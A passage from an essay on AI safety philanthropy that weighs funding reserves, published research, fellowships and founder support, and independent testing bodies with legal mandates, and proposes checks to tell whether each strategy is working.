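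Reserves protect against a crash more directly. An endowment that pays out 4% a year would need $250 million to support an organization that spends $10 million a year indefinitely, which is more than Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant. Two years of reserves would cost $20 million. Reserves usually make more sense for a donor who thinks the important decisions are close, since an endowment would keep most of its money for years that matter less.

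### If ideas are the main channel

A funder that believes this should pay for research in many places, including universities with no ties to the AI safety field. It should also pay for the dull work that lets strangers use a result, such as writing clear instructions, software, test data and drafts that an official could adapt. The Alignment Project's modest grants suit this approach better than one very large grant to a single group.

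Publication is the main protection for funded work, because others can still read and run a published method when its authors, their employer and the original donor are no longer involved. The funder should settle the right to publish before the work starts, including for results that embarrass a company. Some details of hacking or biological weapons have to stay private, but a grant agreement can define those details narrowly and let someone outside the company decide disputes.

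The funder could check its belief by paying three unconnected teams to use a published safety method without contacting the authors. If all three get results as good as the originals, the idea can spread without its authors. If two fail until they contact the authors, much of the necessary knowledge is still unwritten, and the funder should spend more on moving and training people. If the method works everywhere but no company or government adopts it, the funder would have a reason to put money into rules.

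### If people are the main channel

The money should go mainly to people who will hold scarce positions, and to the senior staff who can train them. Participants in MATS's interviews suggested four-week trials, which could test four or five times as many candidates as a normal fellowship but would produce less research. They also wanted mentors to write standardized assessments of each fellow. Both would help employers who can't risk a bad hire. For government work, they recommended placing people directly in congressional offices, agencies and similar bodies, because much of what officials know isn't written down.

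Founders need a different kind of help. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) calls for people to start ambitious safety initiatives. According to Astral Codex Ten, it offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organization, with more for exceptional teams. One reader of Bergal's essay proposed insuring people who leave secure jobs to build the field, paying them $2,000–5,000 a month for up to five years if they fail and can't find decent work. This would cost at most $300,000 per person, and probably far less in most cases, because most people would find jobs within months.

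Donors can best protect money spent on an individual researcher by letting the grant follow the researcher to a new employer. A safety researcher dismissed by a company could then continue at a university or nonprofit, though without the same access to models. Support from several donors also helps, because a researcher who depends on one foundation may hesitate to criticize it.

The funder should change its mind if fellows are only slightly more likely to work in safety than applicants who just missed a place. The difference needed depends on how much time is left. With the invented costs above, a fellowship has to raise the share of participants working in safety by about 25 percentage points to beat hiring experienced researchers if three years remain, but by only about 6 points if ten remain. The funder should also ask employers whether they could have filled the same jobs with equally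 good people, because if so, even a large difference in careers means little.

### If institutions are the main channel

In that case, the funder should pay for organizations that can keep testing, auditing or enforcing after their first leaders leave. Outside evaluators are an obvious place to start, because donations can free them from relying on fees from the companies they examine. The funder should cover individual projects and also ordinary costs such as legal advice, security and computing power.

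The most useful protection for a testing body is a legal mandate, which private money can't buy. A strong mandate would give the body its own budget, a right to the data it needs and a duty to publish, and would make it hard for ministers to remove its head for unwelcome findings. Leicht's *The Flood* describes a draft US bill that would strengthen and fund the country's testing center but override many state AI laws in return. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who presented the draft, have also introduced the Frontier Act. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss just made the case for export controls*, the act would let the government suspend an AI model's development or deployment when a catastrophic risk is imminent.

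Donors can pay for research and lawful advocacy on such bills, but too much money can backfire. Leicht argues that Washington has only a handful of AI safety advocacy organizations, most with similar tactics, and that giving them much more money would provoke opponents and raise suspicion. He favors building a wider range of groups first. A donor could support organizations that already have credibility with different parties and professions, and let them reach their own conclusions.

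If the institution's standards fall when two or three people leave, its mandate was weaker than it looked, and the funder should spend more on those people or on finding successors. The funder should also reconsider if an institution with a secure budget and good access works for several years without changing a release, a safeguard or a rule. Companies may already have been behaving well, so the funder would need to check what the institution recommended and what the companies did next. If the companies kept ignoring serious warnings, more staff would help less than the power to make them comply.
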